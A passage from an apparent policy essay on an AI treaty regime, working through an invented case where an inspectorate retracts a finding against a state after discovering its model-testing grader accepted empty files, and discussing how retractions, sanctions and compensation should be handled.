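Suppose the judges upheld the finding after Model M passed 104 of 400 runs in a rerun, and the inspectorate later discovered a faulty grader. An invented retraction might read:

> On 1 September the judges upheld our finding that State A had broken Article 4. We have since learned that version 2.1 of our grader accepts empty files. As a result, nine of the 27 passes in our test and 30 of the 104 in the rerun were wrong. The corrected totals are 18 of 100 tasks and 74 of 400 runs. At our request, the judges have set the finding aside. We no longer have evidence that Model M was over the limit, though these results do not prove that it was under. All measures based on the finding end today. State A's reply is attached. We are rechecking every result from version 2.1, including those that cleared a model.

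The retraction should go to every government that received the finding and appear wherever the inspectorate published it. The original should stay online, clearly labeled as retracted, because deleting it would make it harder for others to learn what went wrong. State A's reply should have appeared beside the finding from the first day. The judges could remove details of secret tasks from the reply, but not criticism of the inspectorate.

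Sanctions can outlast the reason for them unless the treaty says how they end. WTO retaliation is supposed to last only until the breach ends. But in 2008, the Appellate Body in the hormones dispute could not determine whether Europe's new law had ended the breach, and it called for another round of proceedings. An AI treaty could avoid this by ending sanctions automatically when the judges set a finding aside. In other cases, sanctions could expire every six months unless governments voted to renew them.

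Correcting the finding would not bring back any customers that State A's company may have lost during the pause, and whether the inspectorate owes the company compensation is a separate legal question. The inspectorate can at least delete any copies of the company's files that it no longer needs for rechecking, and require every government that received them to do the same.
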